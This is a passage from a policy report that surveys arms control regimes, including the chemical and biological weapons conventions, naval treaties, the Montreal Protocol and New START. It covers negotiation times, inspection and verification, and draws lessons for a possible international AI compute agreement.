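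Restraint on testing is now less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, however small, but its monitoring network cannot reliably detect tests far below a kiloton. In such a dispute, a member could request an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force, and the inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 countries on the organisation's council. CTBTO staff have nevertheless been preparing for inspections and planned a full field exercise in Namibia for 2026, their first since 2014.

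## What do chemical, biological, naval and environmental agreements add?

Negotiators on chemical weapons, biological weapons and ozone-destroying gases had to deal with private companies and dual-use products, as AI regulators do. Private companies build frontier models, using chips that also have many harmless uses. Governments, by contrast, built the bomb in a few plants that they owned or tightly controlled.

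In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements for lessons about AI: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification. Much of their evidence comes from comparing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an international inspectorate, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

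### Inspectors in private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Satellites are little help, because a nerve-agent factory can look much like a pesticide factory. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, calls the treaty unprecedented in requiring intrusive inspections of commercial plants, and says that inspectors had to be able to visit any of tens of thousands of such plants.

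The Geneva disarmament conference took up chemical weapons in 1968. According to Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, the main obstacle for most of the 1970s was on-site inspection, which Western governments insisted on and the Soviet bloc rejected. In March 1984 the UN confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agents had been used in the war between Iraq and Iran, and a month later the United States presented a full draft treaty. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and the treaty entered into force in April 1997.

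Governments rehearsed inspections well before they had a chemical weapons treaty. In 1988 the conference urged them to hold trials at home, and 17 governments did. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that the trials were also meant to get private companies used to official visits. Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, analysed more than 40 of the trials for the US arms control agency. The inspectors were all citizens of the host country, so the trials left out the interpreters and the more detailed rules that an international team would need. Soviet delegations also visited eight American facilities in 1990 and 1991, including a DuPont plant in New Jersey.

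Even after these trials, nobody knew how much work an inspection would take. Estimates for the same type of plant ranged from three inspectors for three days (9 person-days) to ten inspectors for five days (50 person-days). Ross and colleagues blamed the lack of agreed procedures.

The chemical industry joined the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations in 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, India's authority for the convention. Companies worried most about trade secrets, since some inspectors would be citizens of competing countries. The major American firms supported the treaty anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might add only slightly to the risk of industrial espionage, because spies had many other methods. It also thought companies could protect themselves by covering sensitive equipment. It expected the treaty to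 loosen some export controls, which gave the industry a commercial reason to support it.

AI companies and governments could hold similar trials at data centres without waiting for a treaty. The trials would test whether inspectors can check a claim about a training run without seeing the weights or customers' data. Recruiting inspectors may be harder for AI than it was for chemicals. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year and that of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000–3 million.

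### Lists and thresholds

The convention forbids any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. For routine checks, it sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and ricin, have few or no peaceful uses. A country may possess no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have more commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals widely. One example in OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* is triethanolamine, a shampoo ingredient that can also be made into a form of mustard gas.

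Companies report to their governments, which send declarations to the OPCW. The thresholds below come from UK government guidance (2025), NACWC's *Thresholds* and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Type of chemical | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, most sensitive | BZ, an incapacitating agent that drug makers also use | 1 kg | 10 kg |
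| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Output of thousands of ordinary plants | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

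Smaller companies that fall between the two thresholds must declare their activity but do not have to host inspectors. The last row covers plants that may never have made a listed chemical but might be able to. An AI agreement could use the same structure. Companies would report training runs above one quantity of compute and accept inspection above a higher one, and operators of large data centres would declare their facilities regardless of what they ran there.

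Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the chemical inspection rules have lasted because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A kilogram of BZ is as dangerous today as it was in 1997, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as algorithms improve. Members first changed the schedules of controlled chemicals in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in England the year before. An AI regime would become useless long before then if it took 22 years to revise its thresholds.

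### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cover declared plants. For other suspicions, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

Governments feared that rivals would use this right to spy on military bases and company laboratories. In 1986 Britain proposed managed access, which lets inspectors check one fact while the host hides unrelated secrets. In one version, random selective access, inspectors see only a sample of a building, which they choose themselves. Suppose that 10 of a building's 200 rooms contain weapons work and the inspectors pick 30 rooms at random. They have about an 81 percent chance of entering at least one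 of the ten while seeing only 15 percent of the rooms. Ross and colleagues report that Britain found inspectors could still conclude with high confidence that a site had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

No country has requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Cooper, a British adviser at the talks, explained in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that the negotiators had first imagined such inspections as a dramatic last resort. Governments have since preferred less confrontational missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites.

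Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments do not use the procedure when a great power protects the suspect. The accuser also risks looking foolish or dishonest if inspectors find nothing, and the suspect would then have a clean report to show everyone. Many members have also neglected the preparations. By May 2025, 51 of 193 had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

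For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring data, such as electricity use or chip exports, look abnormal, so no government would have to make an accusation. Governments would still have to agree beforehand on what counts as abnormal, and a trigger that often sent inspectors to innocent companies would soon lose support.

### Destroyed stocks and broken promises

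By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile. The total was 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. Kenyon says the Soviet Union and the United States together had reported about 69,000 tonnes at the end of the Cold War. The treaty allowed ten years for destruction and a possible extension of five, which set a final deadline of 2012. Kenyon notes that stricter environmental standards had made destruction much harder and more expensive.

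The OPCW was much less successful when a government wanted to keep its weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, which outsiders thought had been eliminated by 2016, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that UN and OPCW investigators later concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine bombs in attacks that killed or injured thousands. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, until it completed a list of measures (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). They had never punished a member this way before. Russia's veto shielded Syria at the Security Council.

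After Syrian President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into undeclared sites. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to Newsday. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, and its council restored Syria's vote in July. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). As with the undeclared missiles in East Germany, a change of government made it possible to find the weapons.

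The OPCW has confirmed that a banned weapon was used in Ukraine, but it has not formally determined who used it. Its laboratories found CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use in combat, in samples from three missions. Ukraine (2026) says that Russian drones drop CS grenades to drive its soldiers out of shelters. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the OPCW report did not name the user. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent. Russia has made its own accusations against Ukraine, and at the time the OPCW called both countries' evidence "insufficiently substantiated" (Kyiv Independent's *OPCW*).

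More evidence has since pointed to Russia. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites Dutch and German intelligence findings that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons. It also cites more than 10,000 breaches reported by Ukraine. But the OPCW's director-general reminded members in October 2025 that its staff cannot open an investigation themselves (OPCW (2025)). In March 2026 Britain welcomed the staff's offer of technical help for a Ukrainian-led effort to identify those responsible (UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). An AI inspectorate with the same limits could establish that a model had been misused but be unable to identify who misused it.

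### A ban without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The United States renounced its biological weapons the next year. Kenyon writes that governments at the time believed a ban could work without elaborate verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, more than two decades before the chemical treaty.

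The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, became one of the three governments that keep its official documents, and began a secret biological weapons programme in 1973. Wasil and colleagues write that the programme, known as Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people. Its workers produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and other treaty members had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

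The lack of verification, which Wasil and colleagues blame for the failure to detect the programme, is probably only part of the explanation. Iraq hid its nuclear programme from IAEA inspectors, and biological weapons are easier to hide than uranium enrichment. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. Still, a programme with 50,000 employees would have been much harder to run if foreign inspectors could have asked to see its buildings.

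After the Cold War, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add verification to the treaty. Experts studied possible measures from 1991, and governments negotiated a protocol from 1995. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare important laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The American government also feared that the protocol would expose the secrets of American drug companies and its own biodefence laboratories.

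These objections conflict, because inspections strict enough to catch a determined cheat would expose more secrets. The chemical negotiators had faced the same conflict and settled it with managed access, but they also had the support of a large industry and a list of substances to look for. The drug industry was more hostile to biological inspections, and anthrax found in a laboratory could be for a weapon or for vaccine research.

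The convention still has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to exchange annual reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many send none. Wasil and colleagues reported in 2024 that a support unit of three people handled the paperwork. In 2022 members set up a working group to discuss compliance and verification, among other subjects. It has until the next review conference, due by 2027, to agree on recommendations. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

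AI resembles biology more than chemistry in some ways. In both fields, a small team can do dangerous work with ordinary equipment, defensive research looks like offensive research, and anyone who steals the product can copy it. Governments could agree fairly quickly on an AI treaty that had no verification, but a government that complied could not tell whether any other did. Amodei's proposal for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons has the same problem. The 1972 convention already forbids its members to develop them by any method, so a new ban would add little without verification.

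### A quick deal on battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. When the Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction, and named the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to give up. Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty less than three months later, on 6 February 1922.

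The treaty limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in well-known shipyards, so nobody could hide one. The treaty also saved every government money. American codebreakers helped too by reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if he held out.

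Like battleships, the largest AI data centres are few, expensive and hard to hide, and limiting them would also save the competitors money. But the Washington Naval Treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, which could each weigh up to 10,000 tons, and navies were soon competing to build cruisers of that size. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers secretly exceeded the weight limit, and other countries could not easily measure a ship's weight from outside. A cap on the size of training runs could similarly shift competition towards better algorithms or extra computation after training.

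Japanese naval officers resented the 60 percent limit from the start. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. China might also resent a fixed ratio of AI compute, especially if it reflected the current American lead.

### Limits that governments can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Negotiations began in December 1986 and took nine months, although governments had agreed on a general ozone convention in 1985. The protocol entered into force in January 1989. It requires governments to limit production and consumption, so the burden fell on the relatively few companies that made the gases. DuPont, the largest, had opposed controls but came to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

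Members had to stop importing the controlled gases from non-members in 1990, and they later restricted exports to them too. Poorer countries got extra time to switch and, from 1990, money to help them do it. Every UN member eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. But members can tighten limits on gases already covered without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough under certain conditions, and the decision also binds the countries that voted against it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Adding a new gas still requires an amendment that governments must ratify. The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, needs consensus for every change. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates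 to its control lists, which forced other members to coordinate controls outside it.

An AI agreement could include both measures. Members could start with a loose compute threshold and lower it by vote, and they could restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. The sales restrictions would work only if the countries that control the chip supply chain joined.

The ozone negotiators had several advantages, however. Companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and no government thought that giving up CFCs would make it lose a war. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air, a method that would not detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

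### Bans without the great powers

In October 1996 Canada invited governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it. The United States had asked for an exception for mines in Korea and left the final talks when it did not get one. It did not sign the ban, and neither did Russia or China.

Norway used a similar method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The talks began in February 2007 and produced a treaty in May 2008. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, gives four reasons for this speed: governments had to accept the goal before they could take part, the talks had a two-year deadline, the rules allowed voting so that nobody had a veto, and the talks included campaign groups. According to the paper, 111 countries have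 signed the treaty.

Wan and colleagues recommend this method for autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly, but argue that the ban has made such use more damaging to a country's reputation. The method suits weapons that many countries use, because each country that gives them up protects some civilians, but it suits frontier AI less well. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement without those two countries would cover very few of the models that worry people.

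Even committed members can leave a treaty when a dangerous neighbour has not joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia.

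## How long did the regimes take, and what set the pace?

Governments negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty in under three months and the Chemical Weapons Convention in almost thirteen years. But a signed treaty is not yet a working regime, so the table below separates four intervals:

- **Talks:** from the start of formal negotiations to signature
- **Ratification:** from signature to entry into force
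- **Set-up:** from entry into force to the first working inspections
- **Repair:** from the discovery of a failure to the adoption of a remedy

The talks interval starts when governments opened formal negotiations on each treaty, so it leaves out preliminary contacts and earlier talks on the same subject. There are three exceptions. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the interval starts with the first serious negotiations; for the Biological Weapons Convention, with Britain's proposal; and for the landmine ban, with Canada's invitation.

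The dates are official where possible. Those for New START come from the US Department of Defense, and those for START I come from *START I*, a summary by NTI, an American research organisation. The table also includes the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft.

| Regime | Talks counted from | Talks | Ratification | Set-up | Repair |
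|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Nov 1921 | 3 months | 1 year 6 months | No inspectors | – |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Autumn 1958 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | No inspectors | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | About 3 years | 1 year 8 months | About 2 years | 6 years (Iraq, 1991–97) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | Almost 4 years | 2 years 11 months | No inspectors | None (Soviet programme, known by 1992) |
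| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Nov 1969 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | No inspectors | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months | 1–2 months | 1–2 years (Novichok agents, 2018–19) |
| INF Treaty | Autumn 1981 | 6 years | 6 months | 1 month | None (Russian missile, 2014–19) |
| START I | May 1982 | 9 years 2 months | 3 years 4 months | 3 months | – |
| Montreal Protocol | Dec 1986 | 9 months | 1 year 3 months | No inspectors | – |
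| CFE Treaty | Mar 1989 | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 8 months | Under 4 months | – |
| Comprehensive test ban | Jan 1994 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years | Inspections not yet allowed | – |
| Landmine ban | Oct 1996 | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 3 months | No inspectors | – |
| Cluster munitions ban | Feb 2007 | 1 year 9 months | 1 year 8 months | No inspectors | – |
| New START | Apr 2009 | Almost 1 year | 10 months | 2 months | None (inspections refused, 2022–26) |

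The median negotiation took about two and a half years, and ratification typically took another year and a half. Verification seems to have made the talks longer. The median negotiation took three years for the seven treaties with an inspection system and under two years for the other seven.

The regimes were usually quick to set up because governments had prepared. For example, the United States created its INF inspection agency before the treaty took effect, and 17 governments had rehearsed chemical inspections years in advance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the exception, because the IAEA did not publish the standard inspection agreement until 1972, two years after the treaty took effect.

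### Choosing where to start the clock

New START took less than a year to negotiate, but its negotiators drew most of their inspection methods from START I. The treaty came 28 years after the START I talks began in 1982 and 40 years after the first SALT meeting in 1969. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022) similarly traces the CFE treaty to earlier talks that began in the 1970s. NTI dates the formal end of those talks to 2 February 1989, five weeks before the CFE negotiations opened.

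How long the INF Treaty took depends on which date in the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts as the start. Preliminary discussions began in the autumn of 1980, seven years before signature. Talks resumed in March 1985 after a Soviet walkout, less than three years before the signing. The Soviet Union dropped its demand to link intermediate-range missiles to other weapons only in February 1987, and the two sides signed nine months later.

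Sources also disagree about how long the chemical weapons talks took, because they count from different starting points. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiation, while the Acronym Institute refers to "some 20 years of desultory negotiations". The Geneva conference first took up the subject in 1968 and began work on a convention in March 1980, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists.

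The checks against the spread of nuclear weapons took 51 years to develop, counting from the plans of 1946 to the Additional Protocol of 1997, or 32 years counting from the start of serious treaty talks. Both counts overstate the work involved because they include many years in which the main governments did not want an agreement. New START took one year, but that count leaves out the work already done on earlier treaties. Governments have no earlier treaty on frontier AI to build on, so New START is a poor guide to how long they would need.

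### Shocks, earlier regimes and technical work

Shocks sometimes led to quick agreement, but not always. Exporters drew up their list of controlled nuclear goods within months of India's 1974 test. But after the UN confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, negotiators took another eight and a half years to finish a treaty. Hiroshima was a greater shock than either but led to no agreement on control.

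Governments responded fastest when a small group could act on its own, as the nuclear exporters did. They also moved faster when they didn't need to negotiate a new treaty. The IAEA's governing board could approve the Additional Protocol without reopening the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits within three years of signing it.

Having an earlier regime to build on also helped. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues likewise say in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that the INF, START and chemical treaties all built on earlier frameworks. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they later wanted to.

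However, an earlier regime does not guarantee a successor. The United States and Russia signed START II in 1993, but it never entered into force, and their consultations on a START III ended without result in 2000. The Biological Weapons Convention never gained inspectors. According to an OPCW (2020) fact sheet, the convention also obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another two decades to finish.

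Seismologists had already tried out a monitoring network, which probably shortened the talks on the comprehensive test ban. But scientific readiness did not prompt governments to start negotiating. According to Richards and Zavales, the science was ready a quarter of a century before the talks began.

Political delays can also hold up technical work. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated treaties that would limit nuclear tests and provide for exchanges of geological and seismic data. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, complained that nobody could try these measures until the two countries ratified the treaties, although the results would have helped in planning a complete test ban.

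### Parties, ratification and leaders

Although only two governments had to agree, the four treaties between Washington and Moscow took a median of over four years of talks, compared with a little over two years for the other ten in the table. Part of the reason is that the two superpowers were bargaining over weapons central to their own defence, while the countries that negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions bans went ahead without the governments that objected.

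Larger groups of countries seem to settle for weaker checks. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as how far inspectors could go and whether a host could refuse them. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team chose how heavily to weight each feature, so the exact numbers matter less than the large gap. The paper attributes the high scores to both superpowers having the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks.

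Ratification rules explain some of the longest delays. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries and took effect a little over four years after signature. The comprehensive test ban must be ratified by 44 named countries, nine of which still haven't done so, and it is not yet in force. In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) records more than 20 hearings before the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed.

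A deadline can speed up ratification. American officials feared that election-year politics would delay the Senate's vote on the INF Treaty until 1989. But Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow at the end of May 1988, and The Foreign Service Journal (2012) credits that summit with forcing the vote. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5, and the two leaders exchanged the ratified texts in Moscow.

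START I, by contrast, was delayed because the Soviet break-up left it with five parties. Russia ratified it in November 1992 but would not complete the process until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament debated the question for more than two years, and Russia and the United States rejected its first, conditional ratification. NTI notes that some verification still began soon after signing, including data exchanges and some technical inspections.

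*Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) looked for design features that might explain why governments sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. It found no statistically significant relationship between the share of signatories that failed to ratify and the number of verification measures, the procedures for disputes, or whether an agreement had more than two parties. Agreements with more demanding verification were even ratified by a slightly larger share of their signatories. The paper concludes that domestic politics is the likely cause, but it bases this on individual cases and earlier research because its data do not measure domestic politics. It also studied how many governments fail to ratify, not how long the others take.

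Governments can avoid ratification. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal made it a political agreement, so it didn't need the Senate's approval. They took only 20 months to get from an interim agreement to the full one. But the next American president could also leave without the Senate's approval, and did so less than three years after the deal was reached.

Two of the breakthroughs came after a new leader took office. The INF talks had produced nothing by the end of 1983. In October 1986, a year and a half after taking power, Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in principle, and the two sides settled the remaining issues within 14 months. In the case of New START, American and Russian officials began discussing a successor to START I in March 2007, and in September 2008 the Russian foreign minister said the talks were "not so far heading anywhere". Barack Obama became president in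 January 2009, formal negotiations opened in April, and the two countries signed the treaty a year later.

A new leader was not always necessary or sufficient for an agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in office for more than two years when they agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and START I was signed six years after Gorbachev came to power. A change of government can also undo an agreement. In April 2019, for example, President Trump announced that the United States would abandon the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified.

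Fourteen treaties are too few to separate these causes, especially since most had several at once. The evidence best fits an explanation in which productive talks began when the leading governments' aims changed, and earlier regimes and technical work then made those talks shorter. For AI, this would mean that early work on verification could save years once the United States and China want an agreement, but can't be used to predict when they will want one.

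### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

The fastest large reduction in nuclear weapons was made without a treaty. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, American officials worried that the Soviet government was losing control of its troops. Thousands of nuclear artillery shells were spread across the European part of the Soviet Union. One official called them "a potential disaster waiting to happen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*.

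US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney first proposed removing nuclear weapons from ships and submarines, but President George H. W. Bush wanted a plan for all tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. Cheney returned with one on 16 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reports that the Pentagon had spent three weeks on it.

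Bush announced the cuts on 27 September. The next day, crews moved their bombers out of the alert parking areas at all 11 American strategic air bases. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, writes that by evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. Gorbachev announced matching Soviet steps on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, reaffirmed and extended them in January 1992.

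The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018). The initiatives may not account for the whole reduction, but START I cannot have required it, because that treaty did not enter into force until December 1994.

This speed was possible partly because very few people had to agree. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, describe small teams on both sides, with the US State Department left out until the last moment. Neither leader needed a parliament's approval. The weapons were also losing their military purpose, because modern conventional explosives could do most of the same jobs. Moscow also feared losing control of nuclear weapons in the Caucasus and Central Asia.

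The National Security Archive (2016) also points out that Gorbachev had been urging many of these measures for years. The three weeks therefore cover only the writing of the American plan, after the Soviet side had made much of the case for it.

In *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Corin calls these promises "reciprocal unilateral commitments". They were politically but not legally binding, and neither country had a right to check whether the other kept them. Both governments could accept this because they wanted to get rid of many of these weapons anyway. The United States or China could announce a limit on AI in the same way and invite the other to match it. But each would have to give up something it still wants, so it would have more reason to worry that the other was cheating.

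### The Uppsala count

The record is less encouraging across a larger set of agreements. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan and colleagues classified 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. By their count, governments made 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

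These figures come from a two-day online research event in April 2026. More than 20 teams took part, according to the *AMC Data* page of the Alva Myrdal Centre, which runs the database. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists an article introducing the database as still under review.

The classification is also inconsistent. The team defines verified compliance as checks by an independent body with rights of access, but it lists SALT, which had no inspectors, as an example. Even the INF and START treaties do not fit the definition, because the inspectors worked for the two rival governments. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same database and found that in agreements between two countries, the parties themselves carried out 58 of the 61 verification measures.

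Andersson Sundén and colleagues provide a likely explanation. The database contains 99 measures under verified compliance, and ten of them are promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites. SALT I and the ABM Treaty both contain such a promise. If the team counted every agreement with at least one of these measures, SALT would qualify without any inspections.

The count of zero for the 2000s is also open to question. Five Central Asian countries signed a treaty in 2006 making their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and Baker includes it among the treaties that the IAEA verifies. In the same decade, many countries brought the Additional Protocol into force, which expanded inspections without adding a new agreement to the list.

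The broad pattern probably holds after these corrections. Four treaties in the table above provided for inspections and opened for signature between 1990 and 1996: the CFE treaty, START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the comprehensive test ban. The best-known American–Russian agreement of the 2000s, the Moscow Treaty, had no verification provisions of its own. The count shows that new inspection agreements became rare after the 1990s, but it is too rough to show how rare.

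### Talks that produced nothing

The table lists only signed treaties, which makes negotiation look faster and more successful than it was. It leaves out the talks on the Baruch Plan from 1946 to 1949, the talks on conventional forces in Europe that closed in 1989, the six years of work on a biological weapons protocol that ended in 2001, and the consultations on START III.

Adding those four gives 18 attempts. If each failure counts as longer than any success, the median time for talks rises from about two and a half years to three years and four months, and more than a fifth of the attempts end without a signed agreement. Many other proposals failed before formal talks began, so the true success rate is lower. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those nobody signed, and would be a better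 basis for estimating the odds that a proposed AI agreement succeeds.

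## How much trust did inspection require?

Treaties with inspections took longer to negotiate than treaties without them, and many talks broke down over inspectors. Inspection lets a government check a rival's promises instead of trusting them, but the host takes a risk, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is guarded and what else is there.

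Arming is expensive, and two rivals that both spend heavily may end up roughly where they would have been if neither had. The usual explanation for why they don't agree to limit arms is that each fears the other would cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman reply that a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Their theory therefore addresses why governments refuse such inspections.

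On this account, inspectors need enough access to make cheating too risky, but what they learn must not give their own government such an advantage that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, there is no deal.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a country would gain 10 units by cheating, whether or not it was caught, and would lose 25 units if caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, its expected loss is 25 × *p*, so it would gain on average from cheating only if *p* were below 10/25, or 40 percent.

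Now suppose that inspectors need wide access to military sites to have a better than 40 percent chance of detection, and that this access reduces the host's security by 6 units. The agreement is worth only 5 units to the host, so it would lose by signing. Managed access might let the host cover unrelated equipment and cut the security loss to 3 units. If the chance of detection stays above 40 percent, the host now gains 2 units by signing.

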